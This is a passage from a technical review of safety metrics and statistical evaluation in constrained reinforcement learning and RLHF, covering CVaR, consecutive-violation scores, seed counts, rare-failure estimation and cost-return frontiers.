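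Their comparison with WCSAC on four speed-limit tasks gave mixed results. CVaR is for the worst 10% of episodes, and the figures are averages over three seeds:

| Robot | SAC-Lagrangian, return | SAC-Lagrangian, CVaR | WCSAC, return | WCSAC, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,255 | 597 | 2,756 | 0 |
| Ant | 2,909 | 6.1 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,273 | 6.8 | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 1,164 | 97 | 1,016 | 179.8 |

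WCSAC was clearly better on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. On Ant it was slightly safer but had a negative return. On Walker2d and Hopper, WCSAC had the worse CVaR even though it trained on CVaR, but the Hopper results varied widely between seeds. This version of WCSAC used the same fixed multiplier on every task, so a tuned version might do better.

An algorithm trained to limit CVaR can still incur high costs in the worst cases because it constrains an estimate of CVaR. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC normally adjusts its multiplier using the critic's prediction of CVaR. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. The paper's algorithm instead adjusts the multiplier using the CVaR of the costs the agent has incurred.

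CVaR estimates also depend on the shape of the predicted cost distribution. The version of WCSAC that Tetteh and Fleming tested assumes a normal distribution, so it calculates CVaR from the mean and standard deviation. The ten episodes at the start of this section have a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 43.8. For the worst fifth of them, the formula gives a CVaR of 20 + 1.40 × 43.8 = 81, but the actual value is 100. For the worst tenth, it gives 97 instead of 140.

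For some tasks, no method that Tetteh and Fleming tried could make the worst episodes safe. They examined 38 training runs on the goal and button tasks, using four kinds of stricter constraint. One penalised the agent once it had used up its budget for the episode, and two others used CVaR. As the penalties grew, returns fell to nearly zero while the CVaR stayed far above 25.

They suggest that tail control depends on how often a policy can produce an episode that is both safe and productive. On HalfCheetah, where the robot can always slow down, all 200 test episodes of their own algorithm were within budget, and half had returns above 2,931. On the button task, where the robot may not know how to follow any safe path among the hazards, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns.

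The failure on the goal task may be specific to that setup. ORAC reached its CVaR limit on the same task with a return of 32.8, although it used shorter episodes, trained for five times as long, and targeted the worst quarter of episodes rather than the worst tenth.

### The longest unbroken run of unsafe steps

CVaR identifies episodes with a high total cost, but not whether the unsafe steps came in one long stretch. Eckel and colleagues propose expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to measure this during training. The calculation has five steps:

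1. Choose a part of training, such as the last third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the highest result in each rollout, the batch of episodes that the agent collects before an update.
4. Keep only the highest of these rollout scores, for example the top 10%.
5. Average the scores that remain.

A score of 0.5 means that, in the worst rollouts, the agent was unsafe for half an episode without a break.

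They tested the metric on Circle2D, a simple task in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to a point inside a forbidden circle. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 5. In the hardest version, called Circle2D-3, the circle has several notches where an agent can get stuck without reaching the best safe position. These are the results for four of the five algorithms:

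| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

CPO and WCSAC were both unsafe in 11% of training steps. But late in training, the longest unsafe stretches lasted about 10 of the 50 steps for CPO and about 25 for WCSAC. If the forbidden zone were a hot area that damages the robot after 15 steps, WCSAC's longest stretches would damage the robot while CPO's would not, and the cost rate would not show this difference.

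WCSAC's final policy was nevertheless almost perfectly safe, while CPO's exceeded its cost budget. EMCC measures how the agent explores, so a good score is no evidence that the final policy is safe.

TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest late EMCC because it ignored the constraint and drove straight through the circle, which takes about nine steps, or 0.18 of an episode. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

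The Safety-Gymnasium circling task shows even more clearly that a policy with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. SAC-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of all five algorithms in the last third of training, 0.21. It also had the highest cost rate, 0.33, and its final policies had an average cost of 182.4 against a budget of 25. The robot probably left the safe area repeatedly but returned each time before the run of unsafe steps became long. Since EMCC uses only the longest run in each episode, one run of 20 unsafe steps scores the same as twenty such runs. A single safe step in the middle of a long violation can also halve the score.

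The algorithms are also hard to compare because they collected different numbers of episodes per rollout. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10, or 20 on the circling task, while the three SAC-based algorithms collected one. The highest of ten results tends to be higher than a single result, even if the agents behave identically. Suppose that every episode has a 5% chance of scoring 0.8 and otherwise scores 0.1. With one episode per rollout, half of the top 10% of rollouts score 0.8 and the other half 0.1, so EMCC is 0.45. With ten episodes, about 40% of rollouts contain at least one bad episode, so all of the top 10% score 0.8 and EMCC is 0.8.

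The comparison is therefore unfair to TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. CPO still scored lower than WCSAC on Circle2D-3, and its disadvantage makes that result more convincing. The earlier result for the hopping robot is less convincing, because rollout size alone could explain why TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.09 worse than SAC-LB. Taking the highest result from every ten consecutive episodes for all algorithms would make the comparison fairer.

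### Averaging over start states and prompts

An average over episodes is usually also an average over situations. If a robot has a cost of 250 in one type of layout and 0 in nine equally common others, its average cost meets a budget of 25, but it goes over budget every time it encounters the difficult layout. A robot with a 10% chance of a cost of 250 in every layout, and a cost of 0 otherwise, would have the same average cost, over-budget rate and CVaR. Running each policy several times in each layout would distinguish the two robots.

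The same problem arises in training language models, where the start state is a user's prompt and the episode is the model's response. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added cost constraints to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. They trained one network to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. The harmfulness score is the cost, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

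"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" starts from the requirement that every response to every prompt have a cost of at most 0. Because this is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, the paper instead limits the average cost over prompts and responses, with an adjustable safety margin. After three rounds of training, human annotators judged 2.45% of responses to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. An average constraint can therefore greatly reduce harm in practice, though the later rounds also benefited from new prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful responses.

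The constraint itself guarantees much less here than it would for the robot, because Markov's inequality requires costs that are never negative, and these can be. For example, 99 harmful responses with a cost of 1 and one harmless response with a cost of −99 average 0, so they meet the limit.

An average cost can stay within its limit when very safe responses offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 is within the limit, even though the second response is harmful.

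Their algorithm, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(0, C), so a very cautious response earns no credit. When a response is safe, training only tries to make it more helpful. When it is harmful, training also tries to lower its cost, with a penalty weight that never decreases. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method with an average constraint, on two small language models. The cost network that guided training supplies the average cost and the share of safe responses. GPT-4 acted as a separate judge, mostly on different prompts:

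| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
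| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below the limit of 0, but 23% of its responses were harmful. RePO had the highest share of safe responses on both models, according to both judges. It also had the lowest average cost, so a stricter average limit might have achieved some of the same improvement.

A second experiment by Peng and colleagues is better evidence of compensation. They started with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. Further training with an average constraint did not make the model safer, because it already satisfied the constraint. RePO reduced the number of harmful responses.

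*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet the Safe RLHF constraint. Because the constraint still concerns average harmfulness, a model that is almost certain to meet it could still respond harmfully to many prompts.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the new and original models' costs and compares them percentile by percentile. It adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount. The designer can give some percentiles more weight, and putting all the weight on the highest ones targets CVaR. Percentiles where the new model is worse count as zero rather than as negative, so a model can meet the requirement and still be more harmful than the original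 at some percentiles. Chittepu and colleagues say that these increases in cost typically shrink towards zero as training proceeds.

In their experiment with a small Qwen model and three seeds, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail. It gave safe responses to 97% of prompts, against 93% for Safe RLHF. Choosing by average cost would therefore have selected the model with more harmful responses. However, the CVaR model was less helpful, and the safety scores came from the same cost network used in training. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini chose the CVaR model's response in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. This difference was small relative to the variation between seeds.

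*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that applies CVaR to reward, maximising the average reward of the lowest-scoring share of responses. If a single reward covers both helpfulness and harm, these responses may be useless rather than dangerous, so raising their reward doesn't necessarily improve safety.

Any score over prompts also depends on which prompts are in the test. If a model responds harmfully to 100 of 1,000 adversarial prompts, its harmful share is 10%. Adding 9,000 ordinary prompts that produce no harmful responses lowers the share to 1% without changing the model. A model can also have a low overall share despite a serious weakness in one area. Dai and colleagues define 14 categories of harm. If a test had the same number of prompts in each category, an overall harmful share of 2.45% could mean that about 34% of responses were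 harmful in one category and none in the other 13.

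## How many episodes and seeds does a safety score need?

Researchers estimate every safety metric from a limited number of test episodes and training runs, so a good score can be due to luck. For example, a policy that violates its constraint in one episode out of 50 has a 67% chance of completing a 20-episode test without a violation.

### What a test without violations proves

Suppose that each test episode independently has a probability p of counting as a violation, by whichever definition the designer uses. The probability of seeing no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

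p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95% of such tests would contain at least one violation. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Published tests vary widely in size. *CAPSULE* (2026), whose algorithm adjusts an agent's actions to keep it safe, uses 10 episodes after each training update. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, run 20 for each trained policy. Tetteh and Fleming run 100, Tomilin and colleagues 128, and Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, 1,000. If none of the episodes contains a violation, the limits are:

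| Test episodes | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

To show that violations occur in fewer than one episode in a million, a researcher needs about 3 million episodes without a violation. A single violation raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. With 1,000 steps per episode, 3 million episodes are 3 billion steps. Tomilin and colleagues measured about a million steps per second for CRAX's goal task on one graphics processor. At that speed, the test would take 50 minutes. Safety-Gymnasium reached at most 20,000 steps per second on the same hardware, so the test would take almost two days. On a real robot with one-minute episodes, it would take nearly six years of continuous operation.

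The limit holds only if the researcher did not choose the policy for its success in the same test. Suppose 20 saved policies each have a violation rate of 20%, and the researcher tests each one for 10 episodes. If the results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one policy will have no violations. Yun and colleagues avoid this problem by using 10 episodes to select a policy and then 1,000 to score it.

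Violation rates above zero also have a margin of error. In Tetteh and Fleming's test with two hazards, 6 of 100 episodes went over budget. An exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so 100 episodes are too few to tell whether the policy meets a 10% limit.

### Why tail averages need more data

The typical error of an average, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of the episodes' costs divided by the square root of the number of episodes. CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes, has a larger error because it uses fewer episodes and the highest costs usually vary the most. For example, CVaR over the worst 10% of 100 episodes averages only ten costs.

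Suppose episodic costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, so small costs are common and large ones are increasingly rare. The true CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes is 66. In a 100-episode test, the standard error is 2 for the mean and about 8.6 for CVaR. Reducing the standard error of CVaR to 2 would take about 1,900 episodes.

Estimates are even less reliable when severe episodes are rare. If one episode in 200 has a cost of 1,000 and the others have a cost of 0, the true CVaR is 50, twice a budget of 25. But 61% of 100-episode tests contain no severe episode and produce an estimate of 0. A test with one severe episode produces an estimate of 100, and no 100-episode test can produce the correct value of 50.

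### Testing one policy or the whole algorithm

More test episodes give a better estimate of how one trained policy behaves. They provide no information about what would happen if someone trained the algorithm again, which requires more seeds. Let σₛ be the standard deviation of average cost between seeds, and σₑ the standard deviation of cost between episodes of one policy. With S seeds and n episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall average is

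√(σₛ²/S + σₑ²/(Sn)).

For example, with σₛ = 15 and σₑ = 40:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 5.3 |

Running ten times as many episodes on the same three policies barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 300 episodes over ten policies, each trained with a different seed, reduces it by about 40%.

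A large number of episodes can therefore be misleading. *SGPC* evaluates each algorithm for 500 episodes, 100 for each of five seeds. If none of the 500 contained a violation, the upper limit of 0.6% would apply to the average violation rate of those five policies. The sample size for the algorithm is only five, because each seed produces one policy. If all five policies are safe, the same formula with seeds in place of episodes gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of future runs that could produce unsafe policies. The limit is 63% with three seeds and 26% with ten.

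The mean cost across runs can be within budget even when most runs exceed it. With a budget of 25, five runs with costs of 0, 30, 30, 30 and 30 have a mean of 24, but four of the five are over budget. The opposite can also happen. If seven runs have a cost of 10 and an eighth has a cost of 200, the mean is 33.75, which is over budget, although seven of the eight runs are within it.

A published average can hide an unsafe run. Keswani and colleagues divide cost by the budget and call a policy safe if the average is at most 1. By this rule, their algorithm is safe on every task they tested. On the harder of two tasks in which a car steers to goals, its average cost was 0.65 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have cost about 1.9 times the budget and the other two close to zero.

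Tetteh and Fleming use a stricter rule and count a method as safe only if every seed passes. With the Walker2d robot, one method met their tail limit of 25 on four of five seeds but failed because the fifth scored 28.3. This rule makes a bad run count, but it also penalises researchers who use more seeds. If 90% of a method's runs are safe, it has a 73% chance of passing with three seeds but only a 35% chance with ten. Reporting the number of safe runs out of the total avoids this problem.

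### How many seeds are enough?

Tomilin and colleagues trained their eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of the eight Level 1 tasks in CRAX, then calculated 95% confidence intervals for final return and cost using different numbers of seeds. Half the width of the interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank only slowly after that. They chose ten seeds for their main results, which gave a half-width of about 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

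The usual formula for a confidence interval gives a similar pattern. The interval's half-width is ts/√S, where s is the standard deviation across S seeds and t is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in s. The half-width is 9.0 standard deviations with two seeds, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with 20.

Three seeds are still common, as in the tests by Keswani and colleagues. With a margin of error of 40%, if the measured mean cost is 20, the true mean could be anywhere from 12 to 28, so it's unclear whether the algorithm meets a budget of 25. Three seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On CRAX's robot arm and box-pushing tasks, the intervals were narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

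On the Level 1 goal task, the costs of PPOLag and FOCOPS differed by only 0.2, which is too small a difference for even ten seeds to resolve. With ten seeds, the margin of error on that task was about 5%, or 1.25 at a cost of 25, about six times the difference between the two algorithms. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 300 seeds.

Using more than five seeds makes the average only slightly more precise, but finding an occasional bad run takes more seeds. If one training run in ten produces an unsafe policy, an experiment has a 59% chance of missing the problem with five seeds, 35% with ten and 12% with 20. On the hardest CRAX tasks, the margin was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

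Fewer seeds may be enough when costs are far from the budget. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated a three-seed comparison with six seeds and found largely the same trends. On one task where a car drives in a circle, the three-seed cost was 0.11 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

When the difference between algorithms is small, researchers can check whether it is consistent across seeds. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests whether signals from a model that interprets images and text make PPO-Lagrangian safer. On a driving task, 12.7% of episodes had a cost more than four times the budget with the signals, compared with 13.2% without them. Three seeds and two training lengths gave six pairs of runs, and the version with the signals did better in four and worse in two. If the two versions were equally safe and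 the pairs independent, the version with the signals would do better in at least four of six pairs 34% of the time. The paper concludes that the improvement is not detectable.

### When robust statistics erase the unsafe run

The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. In the example with seven runs at a cost of 10 and one at 200, it drops two runs from each end, including the unsafe one, and gives 10. That is within a budget of 25, even though the ordinary mean of 33.75 exceeds it.

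Agarwal and colleagues argued for the interquartile mean in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). With only a few runs, one exceptional score can dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but it uses only the middle one or two results, so it needs more runs to be precise. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median.

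This argument works well for return, because one exceptionally successful run is poor evidence of what a typical run will earn. But a single high-cost run may account for most of the harm. A designer can discard bad runs before using the policy, but a rare safety failure is harder to spot than a failure to learn the task, because it may appear only in a long test.

Some researchers nevertheless want safety scores to be robust to outliers. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) use the interquartile mean to combine safety results from ten seeds. One of their main metrics is the safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without exceeding a cost budget of 5. They call this count a "robust proxy for safety" because it discards extreme outliers. Like an over-budget rate, it ignores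 how far an episode exceeds the budget. They also report average episodic cost.

Removing individual episodes can also hide harm. A case study by OmniSafe plots the distribution of episodic costs over five seeds after filtering out "data points over 3 standard deviations". If a share q of episodes have the same high cost and the rest have cost 0, the high cost is √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations above the mean. This is more than 3 when q is below 10%, so the filter would remove every harmful episode, however severe. The same case study judges algorithms partly by their maximum violation, which such a filter can only lower.

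Yun and colleagues report the interquartile mean together with the share of safe episodes, the largest violation in any episode and the safety rate of the worst seed, which keeps the worst results visible.

### Estimating failures too rare to wait for

Yun and colleagues can also support their safety claim with a mathematical proof. Even if all 10,000 test episodes for their method were safe, the test alone could not rule out a violation rate of up to 0.03%. The proof covers every starting state they consider, but it assumes that the designer knows exactly how the robot responds to its controls. Without that knowledge, researchers need a faster way to find rare failures or estimate how often they occur.

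In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of how many episodes it can take to observe a rare failure. They used a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling. The typical trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more than the agent had used for training.

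Their adversarial search looks for starting positions that are likely to cause a fall. Earlier versions of the agent fell more often, so a neural network could learn from their falls to predict the risk of each position. The search draws a batch of positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. It needed a median of 33 episodes for the humanoid, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing, and 5 for a simulated car, about 200 times fewer.

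This search can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests risky positions more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ Wᵢfᵢ, with Wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here fᵢ is 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the natural probability of its starting position, and q(xᵢ) is the probability of choosing that position in the test.

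Suppose that 1% of starting positions are risky, and that the agent fails in 1% of episodes from those positions and never from the others. The true failure rate is one in 10,000. If half of the test episodes start from risky positions, those positions appear 50 times as often as they normally would, so each failure is counted as 1/50 of a failure. In 1,000 episodes, about 500 start from a risky position and five of them fail. The estimate is 5 × (1/50)/1,000, or one in 10,000. If the starting positions had been drawn at their normal frequencies, 1,000 episodes would most likely have included no failures.

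Importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For the car, the figures were 750 and 11,000. Faster estimates also help researchers choose between policies. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed under random testing, so the test could not rank those 36.

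Both methods assume that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Importance sampling also requires that every kind of failure can appear in the test. If the network rates a dangerous position as safe, the test will rarely include it and will often underestimate the risk. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) therefore gives every scenario a positive probability in its test. Its starting policy for a four-legged robot fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes, so random testing would need around 280,000 episodes to observe 100 failures.

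Developers of language models have a similar problem, because they may test thousands of prompts before users send billions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) describes how to estimate a model's rate of misbehaviour by simulating its use before release. The estimates were informative about the rates seen after release. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) notes that this approach loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

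In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. A prompt that has never produced a harmful response may still have a small probability p of doing so. They estimate p for each prompt, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs or by sampling many responses, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to forecast the scores of rarer, riskier prompts.

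For example, suppose p is at least 0.1% for the riskiest 1% of prompts and at least 1% for the riskiest 0.1%. A line through these two points predicts that p is at least 4.6% for the riskiest 0.01% and at least 13% for the riskiest 0.001%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider tests, 34% of such forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence.

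The method assumes that the highest scores follow a particular pattern, that the test contains enough high-risk prompts to reveal it, and that later prompts come from the same distribution. People who change their prompts to get around a model's safeguards would break the last assumption. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as in the original test, a much smaller increase than from thousands of prompts to billions. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that their accuracy is extremely difficult to evaluate in practice.

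Eshra and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They generate prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe responses, create variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep 10% in each of three stages and 40% of the final set reaches the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. They used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations.

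The method needs a graded measure of severity, such as the length of a response. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method for the humanoid because a record of only whether the agent failed has no intermediate stages. The result also depends on how the researcher generates prompts. Eshra and colleagues randomly combine words and word fragments from another language model's vocabulary. They caution that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but don't estimate how often real users will encounter the behaviour.

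## How can cost and return be reported together?

Suppose that training produces three policies for the same task:

| Policy | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 25 | 18 |
| Fast | 50 | 20 |

Higher return comes with higher cost, so neither measure can be used on its own to rank the policies. Any way of combining the two requires an assumption about how much return can make up for a given amount of harm.

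### Budgets, dominance and weighted sums

The most common rule removes every policy that exceeds the budget and ranks the rest by return. The moderate policy wins with a budget of 25, but the cautious one wins with a budget of 24. Under this rule, no return can justify exceeding the budget, and reducing cost further below it has no value. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applies the rule by marking the algorithm with the highest interquartile mean return among those that meet a budget of 25. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat lower cost as secondary once a policy is safe, because an overcautious agent can reduce its cost without making progress on the task.

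Policies can be compared without a budget by checking for dominance, which means that one policy is better on cost or return and at least as good on the other measure. The moderate policy would dominate one with a cost of 30 and a return of 15, whatever the designer's priorities. But none of the three policies in the table dominates another, so a designer cannot use dominance to choose between them. A similar difficulty arose in *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of practical planning problems. One algorithm dominated all the others on its inventory task, but some other tasks had five algorithms that no rival beat on both reward and violation.

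A weighted sum of return and cost ranks the policies, apart from exact ties. If the score is return minus w times cost, the fast policy scores highest for weights below 0.08, the moderate one for weights between 0.08 and about 0.53, and the cautious one for higher weights. A fixed weight treats each unit of cost as worth the same amount of return, however much harm the policy already does. *SafeOR-Gym* plots a weighted score over the whole range of weights, so readers can see where the ranking changes.

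Ray and colleagues' objection that no formula gives the correct weight in advance has an exception when the designer wants no violations at all. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. After a violation, the agent receives a reward of −P at every step from then on. In an environment without randomness, the best policy always avoids violations if

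P > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any P above about 0.106 is enough. The formula works because the penalty only has to make every unsafe action worse than every safe one. It cannot give the weight that leads to an average cost of 25.

### Counting episodes that are both successful and safe

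Another approach is to combine safety and success within each episode. Girstl and colleagues do this with the safe goal count described earlier, and with the safe goal rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within the cost budget. They argue that it is often unclear whether more reward justifies a slightly higher cost, and that a single count removes the need to decide. The count also remains comparable when the hazards move, because a safe arrival still counts as one even if a longer safe path lowers a perfect agent's return.

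The count and the rate can rank agents differently. In these experiments, training lasts 500,000 steps and an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that always arrives safely would have a count of 10,000 if it took 50 steps per episode and 5,000 if it took 100, but its rate would be 100% in both cases.

Girstl and colleagues tested their algorithm, SafeDSR, in mazes with one, two and three rooms. In the one-room maze, Lagrangian methods with Stooke and colleagues' multiplier reached safe goal rates above 80%, compared with about 70% for SafeDSR. SafeDSR was the only algorithm to exceed 60% with two rooms and 30% with three. However, Girstl and colleagues had tuned SafeDSR for these mazes and used default settings for most of the other algorithms.

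The safe goal rate does not distinguish between types of failure. Suppose two agents each reach the goal safely in 60% of episodes. In the other 40%, one stays in a safe corner and the other drives through hazards at a cost of 100 per episode. Their safe goal rates are equal, but their average costs per episode could be 0 and 40.

For tasks without a goal to reach, *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the safe reward:

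safe reward = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · 1[Cᵢ = 0].

Here Rᵢ and Cᵢ are the return and cost of episode i, and the last factor is 1 if the episode had no cost and 0 otherwise. A single unsafe step therefore removes the whole episode's return from the total. This suits a requirement of no violations, but when an episode's return is negative, a violation improves the score. For example, an episode with a return of −5 lowers the total if it is safe but counts as 0 if it is unsafe.

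### Plotting return against harm during training

A learning curve usually shows return against the number of training steps. Thomas and colleagues instead plot return against the total number of safety violations so far, which they call their main criterion. A steep curve means that the agent learned the task with few violations. For example, if falls count as violations and two agents have each fallen 100 times, an agent with a return of 2,000 has learned more for the same number of violations than one with a return of 500.

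Their algorithm learns to predict what the robot's actions will do, so it can anticipate some violations without experiencing them. On four simulated robots, with five seeds each, its returns were similar to or better than those of algorithms without a predictive model, and it committed far fewer violations. They also found that a larger penalty reduced violations but slowed learning.

These plots suit training on real equipment. They do not show how long training took, so an agent that needed ten times as many steps could have the same curve. They also count every violation equally. Each point belongs to a policy at a different stage of training, so the curve does not show which combinations of cost and return a designer could choose from after training.

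### How to build a Pareto frontier

A Pareto frontier shows the achievable cost-return pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. Experiments can only approximate it, because researchers can measure cost and return only for the policies they have trained.

One method is to train policies with many fixed penalty weights, as Spoor and colleagues did, and plot the cost and return of each policy. Some algorithms have another setting that can be varied instead. Varying the "safety bias" in *SB-TRPO* produced a roughly straight frontier, and other algorithms usually fell below it.

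Researchers can also retrain an algorithm at several budgets. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and its costs followed the budget on every task. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased the return. Similarly, for the three policies at the start of this section, the first 15 units of extra cost add 8 to the return, and the next 25 add only 2.

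Changing the budget does not always change the policy. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a version of PPO-Lagrangian with the same three budgets on FormulaOne, a simulated driving task. The return stayed at about 63.8, and the cost stayed between 40.7 and 46.5, over budget every time. The experiment used one seed and a million training steps, compared with 500 million for Tomilin and colleagues, so the result may reflect the short training more than the algorithm. A frontier should still use measured costs, because plotting the return against the requested budgets would have suggested that the agent could reach a return of 63.8 at a cost of 15, when its actual cost at that setting was 42.5.

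Both methods need a new set of training runs for every point, so ten seeds at each of five budgets require 50 runs. If researchers then draw the frontier through the best individual runs, they select for luck, which favors algorithms with more runs. Averaging the seeds at each setting first reduces this bias.

### One policy for many budgets

A third method is to train one policy that takes the budget as an input. Bai and colleagues train a sequence model on a fixed set of recorded episodes. The model predicts the next action from recent states and actions, a target for the return still to be earned, and a target for the cost still allowed. If the designer starts an episode with a cost target of 20 and the first steps incur a cost of 3, the target falls to 17. The designer can set a different budget for the next episode without retraining the model.

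An earlier model of this kind, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), learns only to imitate recorded actions that led to the stated return and cost, so it treats the cost budget as a value to match rather than an upper limit. The new model, RCDT, gives more weight to recorded episodes with high return and low cost. It also favours actions with a high predicted return and penalises predicted cost, and the penalty grows when that cost is above a reference level.

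Bai and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks, with three budgets per task. The table gives the averages for each group of tasks. Return is relative to the lowest and highest returns in the recorded data, and cost is a multiple of the budget:

| Tasks | CDT, return | CDT, cost | RCDT, return | RCDT, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (17) | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
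| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

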